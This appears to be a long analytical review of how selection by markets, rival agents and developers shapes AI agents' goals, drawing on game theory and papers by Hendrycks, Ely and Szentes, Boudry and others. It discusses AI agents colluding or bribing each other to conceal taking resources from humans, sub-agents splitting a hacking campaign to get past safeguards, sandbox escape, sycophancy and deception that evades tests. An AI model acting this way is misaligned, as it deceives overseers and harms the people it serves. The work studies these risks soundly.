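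A rare goal can be an advantage in trade. If 99 agents want proofs and one wants forests, each of the 99 will give up about three units of land for one of computing power. The agent that wants forests can then trade its 50 units of computing power for 150 of land, which brings it to 600 units of value. But at that exchange rate, its holdings are worth the same as before. The trade serves its goal without raising its material payoff, so selection doesn't favor it any more than it did before the trade.

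People with different moral views can also trade, as Ord explains in *Moral Trade*. Such a trade leaves both parties feeling that the world is better or that they have better met their moral obligations. Suppose the canal digger's next canal would drain a marsh. The canal is worth 5 units to the digger, and another agent would pay up to 20 to save the marsh. If that agent pays the digger 12 units to leave the marsh alone, both consider the result an improvement.

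The buyer has to trust the digger to keep its side of the bargain, and to believe that the digger would otherwise have dug the canal, or it is paying for nothing. Unlike the exchange of land, this payment affects selection, because it gives the digger 12 more units to grow with for having a goal that somebody else objected to. Buying off one agent can be sensible even where a policy of buying off all of them would be disastrous. If such payments became routine, types that threaten marshes would multiply, and developers might build agents with objectionable goals to collect the money.

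### Whether rival AIs would keep deviants in check

The writer David Brin, the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the engineer Eric Drexler have all defended versions of the idea that AI agents will police one another. People already limit powerful humans by setting rivals against them, as courts do with opposing lawyers, and AI agents could monitor each other faster than any human overseer can.

An agent that grabs resources threatens every other agent that holds some, so the others have a selfish reason to stop it. If its goal is rare, it is also outnumbered. It could recruit accomplices, but any of them might report it. If 20 agents conspire and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting the plot, the chance that at least one does is 64%. With 100 conspirators, it is 99.4%.

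However, capable agents may gain more by making deals with each other than by policing for someone else. If the deviant agent takes resources only from humans, other agents have no selfish reason to act against it. Suppose it can take 100 units from humans unless another agent reports it, and reporting uses up 10 units of the reporter's own resources. If only one agent is in a position to report, the deviant can offer it almost all of the 100 units to keep quiet. To outbid that offer, the humans would have to promise a reward of about 110 units, which is more than they stand to lose.

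If 20 agents can each report independently, the deviant has to pay off all of them and can offer each at most 5 of its 100 units. The humans then need to offer only a little over 15 units to whoever reports first. But if the 20 agents are copies that all make the same decision, they can share the 100 units or collect the reward together, and the humans again have to offer about 110. The chance that a plot leaks also falls, from 64% with independent agents to 5% with copies.

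The dispute therefore depends largely on whether AI agents decide independently, and recent evidence gives reason to doubt that they do. Drawing on three recent incidents, Anderson warns that misalignment caused by what is in agents' context might be dangerously correlated across instances of a model. In one incident, Anthropic agents coordinated while pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malware. In another, a hacking group got around safeguards by dividing its campaign among sub-agents, each of which presumably saw too little of the plan to object. Anthropic also found in 2026 tests that teams of agents reached more effective but less ethical solutions, even though developers had trained each agent to be aligned.

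These results show that agents working on a shared task police each other poorly. They provide much less evidence about agents on opposite sides, like Brin's lawyers, that belong to competing firms, run on different models and would profit from exposing each other.

The obstacles that prevent rivals from settling also make it harder for them to conspire. Rivals may lie to each other about what they can do, and a deviant that promises to share its gains may keep everything once it has won. Better tools for making binding promises would reduce fighting between AI agents but make it easier for them to conspire against humans, and Anderson expects it to be difficult to balance these risks.

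A promised reward is a weaker incentive when humans may be unable to deliver it. If a conspiracy looks likely to take control of everything the humans own, the reward is worth nothing to an agent that reports too late. Potential informers then have to guess what the others will do, and the more an agent expects the conspiracy to succeed, the less reason it has to report.

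## When an unusual goal that others can see is an advantage

An unusual goal that other agents know about can be an advantage if it makes the agent predictably stubborn. Others may then yield to it, and it can end up with more resources than agents that care only about resources. But they may also refuse to trade with it, as the farms do when they read each other's constitutions.

Economists study this with the *indirect evolutionary approach*, which Güth and Yaari introduced in 1992. Agents can have goals that differ from their material payoffs. In the short run, these goals stay fixed, and each agent pursues its goals as well as it can, given how it expects the others to act. In the long run, goals that bring their holders higher material payoffs become more common.

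### A seller that likes to produce

Suppose two agents sell the same product, and the profit on each unit is 12 minus their total output. An agent that produces x while its rival produces y earns x(12 − x − y), which is highest when x is (12 − y)/2. If both agents maximize profit, each produces 4 and earns 16.

Now suppose one of them also values output itself, at 3 per unit. It acts as if the margin were 3 higher and produces half of 15 − y. A profit-maximizing rival that knows this expects high output and cuts its own. Both follow their rules when the agent with the unusual goal produces 6 and its rival produces 3. If the rival doesn't know about the goal, it still produces 4, and the agent earns less than it would by maximizing profit.

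| Situation | Odd agent's output | Odd agent's profit | Rival's output | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible goal, ordinary rival | 6 | 18 | 3 | 9 |
| Hidden goal, ordinary rival | 5.5 | 13.75 | 4 | 10 |
| Both agents have the odd goal, visibly | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

When goals are visible, an odd agent does better than a profit maximizer against either type of rival. It earns 18 instead of 16 against a profit maximizer, and 10 instead of 9 against another odd agent. Odd agents therefore take over whatever their starting share, and each agent ends up earning 10 instead of the 16 that profit maximizers earn against each other. Customers gain because they get 10 units instead of 8, at a lower price.

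Against a profit maximizer, an agent earns the most if it values output itself at 3 per unit. But once every agent values output at 3, one that values it at 2.25 earns slightly more, with a profit of 10.1. If tastes of any strength can arise, the population settles at 2.4 per unit, where each agent produces 4.8 and earns about 11.5.

### Why a slight distortion nearly always helps

If the rival kept producing 4, raising output from 4 to 6 would lower the odd agent's profit from 16 to 12. But the rival cuts its output to 3, which raises the odd agent's profit to 18. *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) calls these two changes the direct and indirect effects of a goal. The direct effect almost disappears when the taste for output is weaker. An agent that values output at 0.1 per unit loses 0.004 through its own behavior and gains about 0.136 through its rival's.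 Profit is nearly flat around its peak, so a small departure from the best output barely lowers it, but the effect of the rival's reaction need not be negligible.

Heifetz and colleagues prove that this holds for almost every game and almost every family of distortions. Some degree of the distortion raises its holder's material payoff, so selection never produces a population that consists only of payoff maximizers. The proof relies on several assumptions:

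- Agents choose from a continuous range of actions, such as quantities or prices.
- They see each other's goals and play an equilibrium, in which each agent's action is best for its own goal given what the other does. The equilibrium is not at the edge of the range, and no other equilibrium lies arbitrarily close to it.
- The population starts with distortions of every degree, positive and negative.
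- A type with a higher average material payoff always grows faster than one with a lower payoff.

The first assumption excludes many decisions that AI agents make. For example, if an agent can only accept or reject a contract, a slight preference for accepting contracts may never change its choice.

The theorem also doesn't predict which direction of distortion will help. In the duopoly, a visible dislike of output would hurt its holder, because the rival would expand. Concern for the rival would hurt too. An agent that counted half of its rival's profit as its own would earn 11.5, and the rival would earn 23. The result changes if each unit the other agent produces raises one's own margin by half a unit, as might happen with products that people use together. Two profit maximizers then earn 64 each, while a visible altruist that counts a quarter of its partner's profit as its own earns 64.3,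 because its extra output encourages the partner to produce more.

More competitors can strengthen the effect. If ten profit maximizers share the original market, each earns about 1.2. If one of them visibly values output at 5.4 per unit, it produces 6 units, the other nine cut their output to 0.6 each, and it earns 3.6.

Owners can use the same effect deliberately. Heifetz and colleagues note that in almost every strategic interaction, a player gains by hiring a delegate whose preferences differ from its own. Alger and Weibull (2013) mention in *Homo Moralis* that in a market like the duopoly, a firm makes more profit if its manager's contract rewards sales as well as profit and its rivals know this. An AI agent might therefore have an odd goal because its owner wanted competitors to see it.

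### How much the others need to see

Suppose a rare agent has an unusual goal that rivals recognize in only some of their dealings with it, and the agent can't tell when they do. In the duopoly, a taste of 3 per unit is then an advantage only if rivals recognize it at least 61% of the time, while a taste of 0.5 per unit requires only 12%. Imperfect visibility therefore favors mild distortions over strong ones, although mild ones also gain little. Heifetz and colleagues prove that in a similar duopoly, profit maximization still doesn't take over if agents see each other's goals with some random error.

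In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) study agents that can see each other's preferences, agents that can't, and the cases in between. If agents can't see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be an equilibrium of the game in material payoffs. Each agent's action then earns it as much as possible given what the other does, even if neither agent cares about earnings. In the duopoly, that means 4 units each. If they can, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other way of playing gives them a higher average payoff. In the duopoly, that would mean 3 units each and a profit of 18.

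Visible goals made the sellers poorer in the earlier result but can help here because Dekel and colleagues allow a much wider range of preferences. If agents differ only in how much they like output, nothing reverses the overproduction. But suppose newcomers produce 4.8 when they meet the residents, as the residents themselves do, and 3 when they recognize one of their own type. They earn 11.5 from residents, like everyone else, and 18 from each other, so they spread once they start to meet each other.

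Such a newcomer may be easier to create among AI agents than among people, since an owner can instruct an agent to be lenient with others that have the same instruction. The efficient result is less certain if agents also choose whom they deal with. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) finds that, in that case, selfish preferences and preferences for efficiency can each fail to prevail.

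A leak of an agent's full instructions in one deal out of a hundred might matter more than a faint hint in every deal. Dekel and colleagues found that an inefficient equilibrium can become unstable if agents sometimes receive a signal that fully reveals an opponent's preferences, however rarely this happens. *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo, 2017) shows that if the signal is almost uninformative, every *strict* equilibrium, in which an agent would lose by changing its action, remains stable no matter how often the signal arrives.

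### Hidden goals that meet their own kind

A goal that nobody can see may still spread if its holders mostly interact with each other. According to the literature review in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021), visibility and this kind of assortment are the two major mechanisms researchers have found for keeping social preferences stable.

Alger and Weibull consider a large population of agents that meet in pairs and can't see each other's goals. Their *index of assortativity*, σ, is the chance that a member of a very rare type meets another member of that type. It is 0 if agents meet at random. For a trait that siblings inherit from one of their parents, it is one half. Let π(x, y) be the material payoff from playing x against y. The stable preference is to maximize

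(1 − σ) π(x, y) + σ π(x, x)

The first term is the agent's own payoff. The second is the payoff it would get if everyone acted as it does, which Alger and Weibull compare to Kant's rule of acting only on principles you could want everyone to follow. An agent with this preference is partly selfish and partly moral, with weight σ on morality.

The weight equals σ because a rare newcomer meets its own type with probability σ and a resident with probability 1 − σ. If the newcomer plays x and residents play y, its average payoff is the expression above. The residents already choose the action that maximizes this expression, so a newcomer that acts differently can only do worse.

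If the duopolists meet their own type half the time in this sense, the stable output is 3.43 and each earns 17.6. Newcomers that produce 4 earn an average of 17.1, because they earn more against residents but less against each other. In the Hawk–Dove game where an injury is ten times as bad as the prize is good, the same assortment lowers the frequency of fighting from 10% to 3.3%.

A low level of assortment may not change how agents behave. Alger and Weibull use a Prisoner's Dilemma as an example, a game in which each player always earns more by defecting, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In their version, each player earns 5 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 7 and the cooperator earns 2. Partly moral agents still always defect when assortment (σ) is below a quarter. They cooperate some of the time when it is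 between a quarter and two thirds, and always cooperate when it is above two thirds.

When σ is 0, the formula reduces to selfishness. The result therefore protects an unusual goal only if copies of an agent meet more often than they would by chance, which depends on who deploys them and where. The result also favors one particular goal, so an agent that likes digging canals gains nothing from meeting others that do unless they treat each other better than the residents do.

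### Conscience and its mimics

Robert Frank argued in 1987 that a conscience can serve as a commitment. An agent that would hate to cheat is a good partner for deals in which cheating would be profitable and hard to detect. It gets those deals if others can tell it has a conscience. Frank accepted that the signs of a conscience are imperfect and that selfish individuals may imitate them.

The duopoly shows how strong the incentive to imitate can be. Suppose a profit maximizer gives every sign of liking output. Its rival expects it to produce 6 units, so the rival produces 3. The mimic then produces only 4.5 and earns 20.25, more than the 18 that a real output lover earns. As mimics therefore spread, the signs become less informative, rivals stop cutting their output, and the advantage of the real goal disappears. Robson and Samuelson (2011) argue that this may lead to an endless cycle in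 which new signs appear and new mimics follow.

*Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) models the ability to deceive and the ability to read others' preferences as evolving together with the preferences. Whether others can see a goal then depends on selection and can change over time. If hiding a goal increases profit, a developer can't assume that agents that are easy to read today will stay that way.

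A more basic objection to explaining unusual goals by their strategic value is that an agent could gain the same advantage by visibly committing to a strategy. A profit maximizer that could visibly bind itself to produce 6 units would earn 18 without liking output. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton point out in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* that the usual models exclude such strategies by assuming that agents always play an equilibrium under their own preferences. Without that assumption, selection may no longer favor preferences for helping or harming others. They argue that the explanation can still work if complex strategies reduce an agent's fitness, because an agent that dislikes cheating doesn't need a list of the situations in which to act as if it did. Whether this gives AI agents a reason to have unusual goals depends on how much a long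 list of instructions would disadvantage them, and that disadvantage could be small.

### Harming a rival to get ahead

Spite can spread without being visible if selection compares an agent directly with the agent it harms. Suppose the two sellers are the whole population, and the spiteful one produces 6 while the other produces 4. The margin falls to 2, so the spiteful seller earns 12 and its rival earns 8. Both earn less than the 16 they would each earn if both produced 4, but the spiteful seller's share of the population grows because it earns more than its rival.

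An agent that wants the largest possible lead over its rival would behave this way. In this market it produces 6 whatever the rival does. If both agents have this goal, the profit margin falls to zero and neither earns anything.

Alger and Weibull cite a 1988 paper by Schaffer on why small populations are different. A lone newcomer never meets its own type, but residents sometimes meet the newcomer, so the harm it does falls only on its competitors. In a large population, too small a share of them is harmed for this to matter. If N sellers pair off at random and all but one produce 4 units, the exception earns more than the others' average by producing more only if its extra output is less than 4/(N − 1). This limit is 4 units in a population of two, 0.44 in a population of ten and 0.04 in a population of 100.

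However, the limit doesn't shrink in this way if everyone sells in a single market. All the sellers then get the same margin, so whoever sells the most earns the most as long as the margin is positive. Population size is therefore a poor guide to the pressure toward spite unless we also know how many other agents each agent can harm at once.

Visible spite can be an advantage in a large population too. A profit maximizer that knows its rival only wants to earn more than it does will produce 3 units, which gives the spiteful agent a profit of 18.

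The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent conflict between AI systems, has studied how training could produce such goals. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. The definition includes vengefulness and hostility to particular groups, but not punishment used only as a deterrent. A spiteful agent is more likely to choose a destructive conflict over a settlement, because it counts its opponent's losses as gains.

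They describe four ways that training could select for spite:

- Spite can be a commitment. If others believe that an agent will accept large losses to hurt them, they give in to more of its demands.
- It can directly raise an agent's score, for example if developers keep whichever agent does best relative to the others.
- An agent can pick it up by imitating people who retaliate even when they gain nothing by it.
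- A useful disposition can generalize badly. If agents cooperate throughout training because they fear a terrible punishment, nobody ever carries out the punishment, so training never corrects an agent for being too harsh.

Proposed remedies for spite include selecting agents by absolute performance, replacing zero-sum games in training with other tasks that teach the same skills, rewarding agents for benefiting others, and filtering vengeful examples out of the data. One difficulty is finding tests that distinguish a spiteful agent from one that punishes for good reasons.

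Removing spite could also backfire, since others may offer worse deals to an agent they consider less spiteful. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small because other agents often won't know enough about an AI's training to adjust their behavior. That seems reasonable, but if others hardly react to how spiteful an agent is, spite is also of little use as a commitment. The case for intervening then depends mainly on the other three mechanisms, particularly scoring agents against each other, which works even if nobody can see an agent's goal.

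Macé and colleagues think their remedies are moderately more likely to help than to harm, and they aren't confident that anyone can reduce spite in an AI whose goals have already gone wrong in other ways. They rely mostly on theory and evidence about humans, so it is still unclear how often training produces spite.

### A constraint that erodes its own support

Software might solve the problem of mimics. If others can verify that an AI agent is incapable of cheating, nobody can fake the constraint. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, ask what happens when people can choose such an agent to act for them. In their model, selection acts on people's preferences, and AI products become more or less common as demand for them changes.

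In Ao and Wu's illustration, people meet at random and play one round of a Prisoner's Dilemma through their AI agents. Each person gets 3 if both sides cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one side defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Some people are selfish. Others are *conditional cooperators*, who get extra satisfaction worth 3 from mutual cooperation, but no extra resources. They want to cooperate if the other side is likely enough to do the same, but nobody can see anyone else's preferences. Each person chooses either a moral AI, which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained AI, which can also defect. Both sides see which type of AI the other has chosen before they act.

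Without the moral AI, conditional cooperators can trust one another only if they make up at least half of the population. Below that share, everyone defects and earns 1, so selection doesn't change the two types' shares.

Now suppose the moral AI is available and a third of the people are conditional cooperators. In equilibrium, 60% of them choose it, which is a fifth of the whole population. Conditional cooperators who keep an unconstrained AI cooperate with this fifth, while selfish people exploit it. The average material payoffs are:

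| Type of person | AI chosen | Material payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Unconstrained | 1.8 |
| Conditional cooperator | Unconstrained | 1.4 |
| Conditional cooperator | Moral | 1.0 |

The people with the moral AI don't regret their choice, because their satisfaction from mutual cooperation makes up for the lower material payoff. But selection acts only on the material payoff. Conditional cooperators average a payoff of 1.16, compared with 1.8 for selfish people, so their share of the population falls, and demand for the moral AI falls with it. Once conditional cooperators are down to one sixth of the population, the moral AI is no longer worth choosing. Everyone then defects again, and selection stops. If the moral AI had never existed, conditional cooperators would still be a third of the population.

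Ao and Wu contrast their model with Hendrycks's (2023) argument that a constrained AI may lose to an unconstrained one, which can behave well when that is useful and still take other profitable actions. In their model, people want the moral AI because of its constraint, but it loses its users because it makes them easy to exploit.

Making the AI harder to recognize protects the conditional cooperators. If each side sees the other's AI only two thirds of the time, people stop choosing the moral AI sooner, and the conditional cooperators fall to a quarter of the population instead of a sixth. If the moral AI's constraint fails 20% of the time, however, its users occasionally get to defect, so the AI stays attractive for longer and the conditional cooperators fall further, to a seventh.

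The model determines the direction of change but not its speed. People's preferences may change over generations, while AI products change in months, so a moral AI could be useful for a long time before it undermined its own support. The result also depends on the moral AI cooperating with everyone, including people who are visibly free to cheat it. Ao and Wu mention earlier work by Tennenholtz (2004), in which programs that read each other before acting can cooperate even in a single round. An AI that cooperated only with others under the same constraint would presumably be much harder to exploit.

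The right to refuse an interaction can have a similar effect. Suppose either person can walk away after seeing the other's AI, in which case both get some payoff between 0 and 3. In one equilibrium, everyone chooses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Selfish people choose it too, because nobody would deal with them otherwise. Everyone earns 3, and selection no longer acts against conditional cooperators.

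The right to refuse can stop the decline of conditional cooperators but can't reverse it, because selfish people can adopt the moral AI and keep their preferences.

Ao and Wu also find equilibria with refusal in which selfish people still do better than conditional cooperators. If walking away yields 0.5, this can happen even when conditional cooperators are only a twelfth of the population, a share at which they are not at a disadvantage in the original model. Whether the right to refuse protects conditional cooperators therefore depends on which equilibrium people expect. If only one person refuses unconstrained agents, that person loses those deals without changing what anyone else chooses.

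## Selection by developers, buyers and AI designers

An AI agent can compete well with every other agent and still disappear because nobody runs it again. Developers choose which version of a model to train further, and customers choose which one to pay for. For now, these choices probably affect the survival of an agent with an unusual goal more than anything other agents do. Their effect depends on how much developers and customers can see of the agent's behavior and goals, and on how long people keep making these choices.

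### Hendrycks's two premises

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects people to lose control of these choices. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behavior. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

He supports the first premise by arguing that AI agents will meet Lewontin's conditions. Agents will vary, because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. New agents will resemble old ones, even when trained from scratch, because developers reuse the architectures, data and training environments that worked before. And some agents will spread faster than others. Competition then removes the people who might have steered the process. A company whose AI has gone a year without needing correction will be tempted to stop checking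 its work, and a company that keeps checking may fall behind. Eventually AIs design other AIs, perhaps many generations within minutes, and the first designers' intentions hardly matter.

One reason for the second premise is that an unconstrained AI has more options. For example, an agent that breaks the law only when nobody would notice has an advantage over one that never breaks it. Hendrycks expects deception, power-seeking and self-preservation to spread for similar reasons. If some developers build altruistic AIs anyway, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

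Hendrycks defines selfishness as behavior that helps an agent's own information spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. This definition makes the second premise easy to accept but the conclusion hard to interpret. A translation program that spreads because it translates well is also spreading its own information. If that counts as selfish, many selfish AIs are harmless, and if it doesn't, Hendrycks has to explain why harmful ways of spreading would beat helpful ones. One reason is that an agent willing to break the law has more options, but customers and courts also react to lawbreaking. Hendrycks's list of traits that could help an AI spread starts with being useful to its user, followed by merely appearing useful.

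### What the Price equation can settle

Hendrycks appeals to an equation by George Price as the formal justification for applying natural selection to AI. It describes how the average of any trait z changes from one generation to the next. In the form that Harris derives, with f for fitness and f̄ for average fitness, it is

change in average z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + average of (z′ − z)

The first term is the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, which is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more successors. The second term weights each agent by its number of successors, and z′ is the average trait among those successors. The equation holds because selection changes a type's share from x to xf/f̄, which shifts the average of z by exactly the covariance, and any other change must come from successors that differ from their predecessors.

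Suppose half of all agents never break a rule, while the other half break a rule in 20% of their tasks and attract 10% more customers as a result. The average rate of rule-breaking is 10%, and one round of selection raises it to 10.5%. But if developers also retrain every successor to break rules 10% less often than its predecessor, the average falls to 9.4%. Retraining outweighs selection in that round if it lowers the rate by more than about 4.5%. Without new variants, selection cannot push the average above 20%, because no agent breaks rules more often than that.

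The equation holds for kindness as well as selfishness, so it can't predict which will spread. Hendrycks's conclusion depends on two factual claims about markets and laboratories: that selfish agents leave more successors, and that this outweighs whatever developers do in training.

### Customers and contracts

The economist Tyler Cowen thought that such a strong conclusion called for a formal model. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, an April 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, he named two things any model should include.

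Cowen argues that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days. Few people look for ruthless employees or research assistants, so it isn't obvious that they would choose ruthless AIs. He admits that this depends on context, and that finance may be an exception.

People can also offer AIs contracts. Suppose an agent uses up 30 units of its own to produce 100. The owner can charge it a fixed fee of 60 units and let it keep what it produces. The agent then gains 10 units by working and loses 60 by doing nothing, so it works without supervision. If an agent dislikes risk, the owner has to protect it from bad luck by tying its pay less closely to results, and it will work somewhat less. Cowen adds that people might stop investing in AIs that did no work, which would again be a form of selection.

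Such contracts work on any agent that wants the payment, even one that will spend its 10 units on useless canals. They can therefore make an agent with an unusual goal useful to its owner without making such agents rarer.

### Natural selection or breeding

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but consider these a minimal test that some very unusual cases of evolution also pass. They use a framework by Godfrey-Smith that places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions. Along each dimension, a population can be closer to or further from textbook natural selection:

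- **Copying:** Textbook evolution copies accurately but makes occasional small mistakes. It is unclear whether the changes in AI will come from copying errors or from deliberate design.
- **Continuity:** Small changes usually have small effects on fitness, so a population moves gradually. Engineers can replace a whole design at once.
- **Source of success:** The fittest individuals succeed because of their own traits rather than by accident.
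- **Inheritance:** Traits pass from a few parents to their offspring. AI developers also borrow from competitors, which tangles the lines of descent.
- **Direction:** Nobody plans the variation. Engineers can partly predict what a change to an AI will do.

Boudry and Friederich give the last dimension the most weight. They argue that when intelligent planners choose the variants, evolution looks more like animal domestication. A breeder may select as harshly as nature does, keeping only the best animals of each generation, and still end up with docile ones. Developers can likewise select AI agents for obedience.

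Hendrycks describes how Microsoft helped its browser, Internet Explorer, by preventing users from removing it. When a product owes its success to that kind of advantage, selection on its other traits is weak, so an unusual goal could spread or vanish with the product by luck. Competitors can also borrow a useful technique from an agent, which lets the technique spread without the agent's other traits, including its goal.

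Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that if superintelligent AIs "go feral", meaning that they reproduce without human supervision, competition among them could produce dangerous drives for survival and dominance.

### Whether the breeders keep control

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment, but they worry that AI development is moving toward the second. Boudry replied in May 2026 with *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* in Quillette. He goes through their objections one by one in a longer version on his own site, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*

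Part of the dispute is about how to classify existing systems. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents rewrite their own code, and the versions that do well on two sets of programming tests are more likely to have successors. Müller and colleagues see it as a step toward an ecosystem. Boudry counts it as breeding, because people chose the tests. His example of a real ecosystem is Tierra, a simulated world in which programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved, and so did parasites of parasites, but only inside the simulation.

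Müller and colleagues also object that farmers bred cows for milk, which didn't make cows harder to control, whereas developers breed AIs for intelligence. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. The comparison is weak because a chess program can't win more games by escaping from its owner, while an agent with tools and network access may well complete more tasks by getting around a restriction. A commenter on Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* brings up the OpenAI agents that broke out of a sandbox and hacked the company Hugging Face. People had bred those agents, so domestication doesn't guarantee obedience. But the break-in would be a step toward ferality only if it led to more copies of such agents.

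Another objection is that many people now copy and modify AI models. Even if a developer selects for docility, a platform may then select for engagement and criminals for skill at attacking others. Boudry points out that countless farmers and dog owners also had their own criteria and produced many breeds instead of one dominant type. He regards an AI that criminals have bred for crime as a product of human intentions, much like an addictive cigarette. This is a fair point about responsibility, but it doesn't make the criminal AI less common. With many breeders, an unusual goal can survive if only a few of them like it, whether or not it is harmless.

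Developers have the most difficulty selecting against traits they can't easily detect, such as deception. Boudry says that deception currently lowers a model's fitness, because laboratories retrain models when they notice it. In *What Does AI Want?* he adds that a deployed model has nothing at stake when it deceives someone, because its future copying doesn't depend on the deception. That seems too strong. If users prefer a model that flatters them, and its developer uses their ratings to train the next one, then copying does depend on flattery. Boudry himself says that today's AIs are sycophantic because companies are under pressure to make them helpful.

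Retraining can also select for deception that is harder to notice. Suppose tests catch 95% of clumsily deceptive models and 50% of subtly deceptive ones, and developers discard every model they catch. After one round, the ratio of subtle to clumsy models is ten times what it was. Subtly deceptive models still become rarer relative to honest ones unless each one that passes gets more than twice as many copies as an honest model.

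Müller and colleagues warn that any imperfect attempt to contain evolving AIs would favor the ones that resist it, as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees that this applies to feral AIs, and he thinks some will probably get loose one day, by accident or through malice. He expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with tame AIs hunting the feral ones. A reader of his essay adds that feral dogs still wag their tails, so AIs that escaped after generations of breeding for docility might remain fairly docile. That could give people some time, although AIs that redesign their successors could lose this docility much faster than dogs do.

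Both sides want to prevent the release of self-replicating AIs. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues recommend keeping AI reproduction under complete, centralized human control.

### Machines that make machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) gives a formal model of how well buyers can select AIs. In the model's economy, AIs run the machines that make goods for people, and they also make the next generation of machines. They don't compete with humans for anything.

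Hardware and electricity together produce output. Part of the output replaces the hardware, which lasts one period, and people consume the rest. The supply of electricity is fixed. Ely and Szentes keep the production function general, but a simple example is

output = 4HE / (H + E)

where H is the number of machines and E is the amount of electricity. With 100 units of electricity, people can consume the most if there are 100 machines. These produce 200 units, of which 100 replace the machines and 100 go to people. If there were 300 machines, they would produce 300 units and need all of it to replace themselves.

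The software in each machine has a parameter h. The machine first makes h copies of itself, including the software, and turns any remaining output into consumer goods. Its owner can't change h and only decides how much electricity to buy. The efficient machine has an h of 1, because it replaces itself once. Suppose a copying error produces a machine with an h of 1.5. If it gets the usual one unit of electricity, it makes one and a half copies and half a unit of consumer goods. The number of these machines will grow by half in every generation as long as each gets the same electricity as other machines.

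If buyers can read the software perfectly, prices can stop this. Suppose machines with an h above 1 sell for nothing. The owner of the faulty machine then earns half a unit from consumer goods and pays one unit for electricity. The owner would also lose money with any other positive amount of electricity, so the machine stays switched off. Ely and Szentes prove in their first theorem that an efficient economy can be evolutionarily stable in this way. Transparency doesn't guarantee stability, though, because the efficient economy is also in equilibrium if every machine sells for the same price as a unit of consumer goods. Owners then don't care which of the two their machines produce, and the faulty type spreads.

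If buyers can't distinguish machines at all, every machine sells for the same price and gets the same electricity. Any type with an h above 1 then outgrows the efficient one. According to the second theorem, the only stable equilibrium is the one with 300 machines. In that equilibrium, nobody has anything to consume, and each machine gets just enough electricity to produce one unit, so even the most self-promoting machine can't make more than one copy.

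### Why good monitoring isn't enough

Real buyers are in between, since they can observe an AI's performance without fully understanding its software. In the paper's third case, buyers see a reading that equals the number of copies a machine made plus a random error between −a and a. Ordinary machines make one copy each, so their readings lie between 1 − a and 1 + a. Buyers pay the same price for any machine with a reading in this range, because in equilibrium they know it is ordinary.

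A machine with a slightly higher h gives itself away only if its reading exceeds 1 + a. Let G(x) be the probability that the error is at most x, and g(x) its density, which is the rate at which G rises at x. The machine escapes detection with probability G(1 + a − h). Assume the worst for it, that the market destroys all its copies if it gives itself away. It then leaves at least

h × G(1 + a − h)

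copies that buyers treat as ordinary, on average. For an h of 1 this is exactly 1. To find out what happens when h rises a little, Ely and Szentes take the derivative, which is their Equation 9:

G(1 + a − h) − h × g(1 + a − h)

The first term is the gain from making more copies, and the second is the loss from a greater risk of detection. As h approaches 1, the first term approaches G(a), which is 1 because the error never exceeds a. The second approaches g(a), which is zero if the density is continuous, because a continuous density must fall to zero at the largest possible error. The derivative is then 1, so a machine that promotes itself slightly more than the others outgrows them.

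As the deviation gets smaller, the gain falls in proportion, but the risk of detection falls much faster. The table shows this for an a of 0.1 and two kinds of error. Peaked errors are most likely near zero and become steadily rarer toward 0.1. Flat errors are equally likely anywhere in the range.

| Copies made | Risk of detection, peaked errors | Copies that escape, peaked errors | Risk of detection, flat errors | Copies that escape, flat errors |
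|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.005 | 0.1% | 1.004 | 2.5% | 0.980 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 | 5% | 0.960 |
| 1.02 | 2% | 0.9996 | 10% | 0.918 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.919 | 25% | 0.788 |
| 1.1 | 50% | 0.55 | 50% | 0.55 |

When errors are peaked, buyers eliminate machines that make 5% too many copies but not those that make 1% too many. More precise monitoring lowers the threshold for elimination but doesn't remove it. Ely and Szentes conclude in their third theorem that unless the software is perfectly transparent, the only stable equilibrium is one in which machines make only machines.

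### How much depends on the assumptions

The proof fails for flat errors, because their density jumps to zero at the edge of the range instead of falling smoothly. If the market destroys everything outside the range, every deviation loses, as the last column shows, so the efficient economy can be stable. Continuous errors are probably more realistic, but it is a little surprising that humanity's fate in the model depends on the shape of the error distribution at its edge.

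The theorem also doesn't establish how quickly deviations spread. With peaked errors and an a of 0.1, the most successful small deviation gains about 0.5% per generation even under the harshest possible market penalty, so its ratio to ordinary machines grows a thousandfold within 1,400 generations. If a is 0.01, the advantage shrinks to 0.005% and the same growth could take up to 138,000 generations. Growth that slow is no threat among models that developers replace once a year, but software that copies itself every few minutes might go through that many generations in a year or two.

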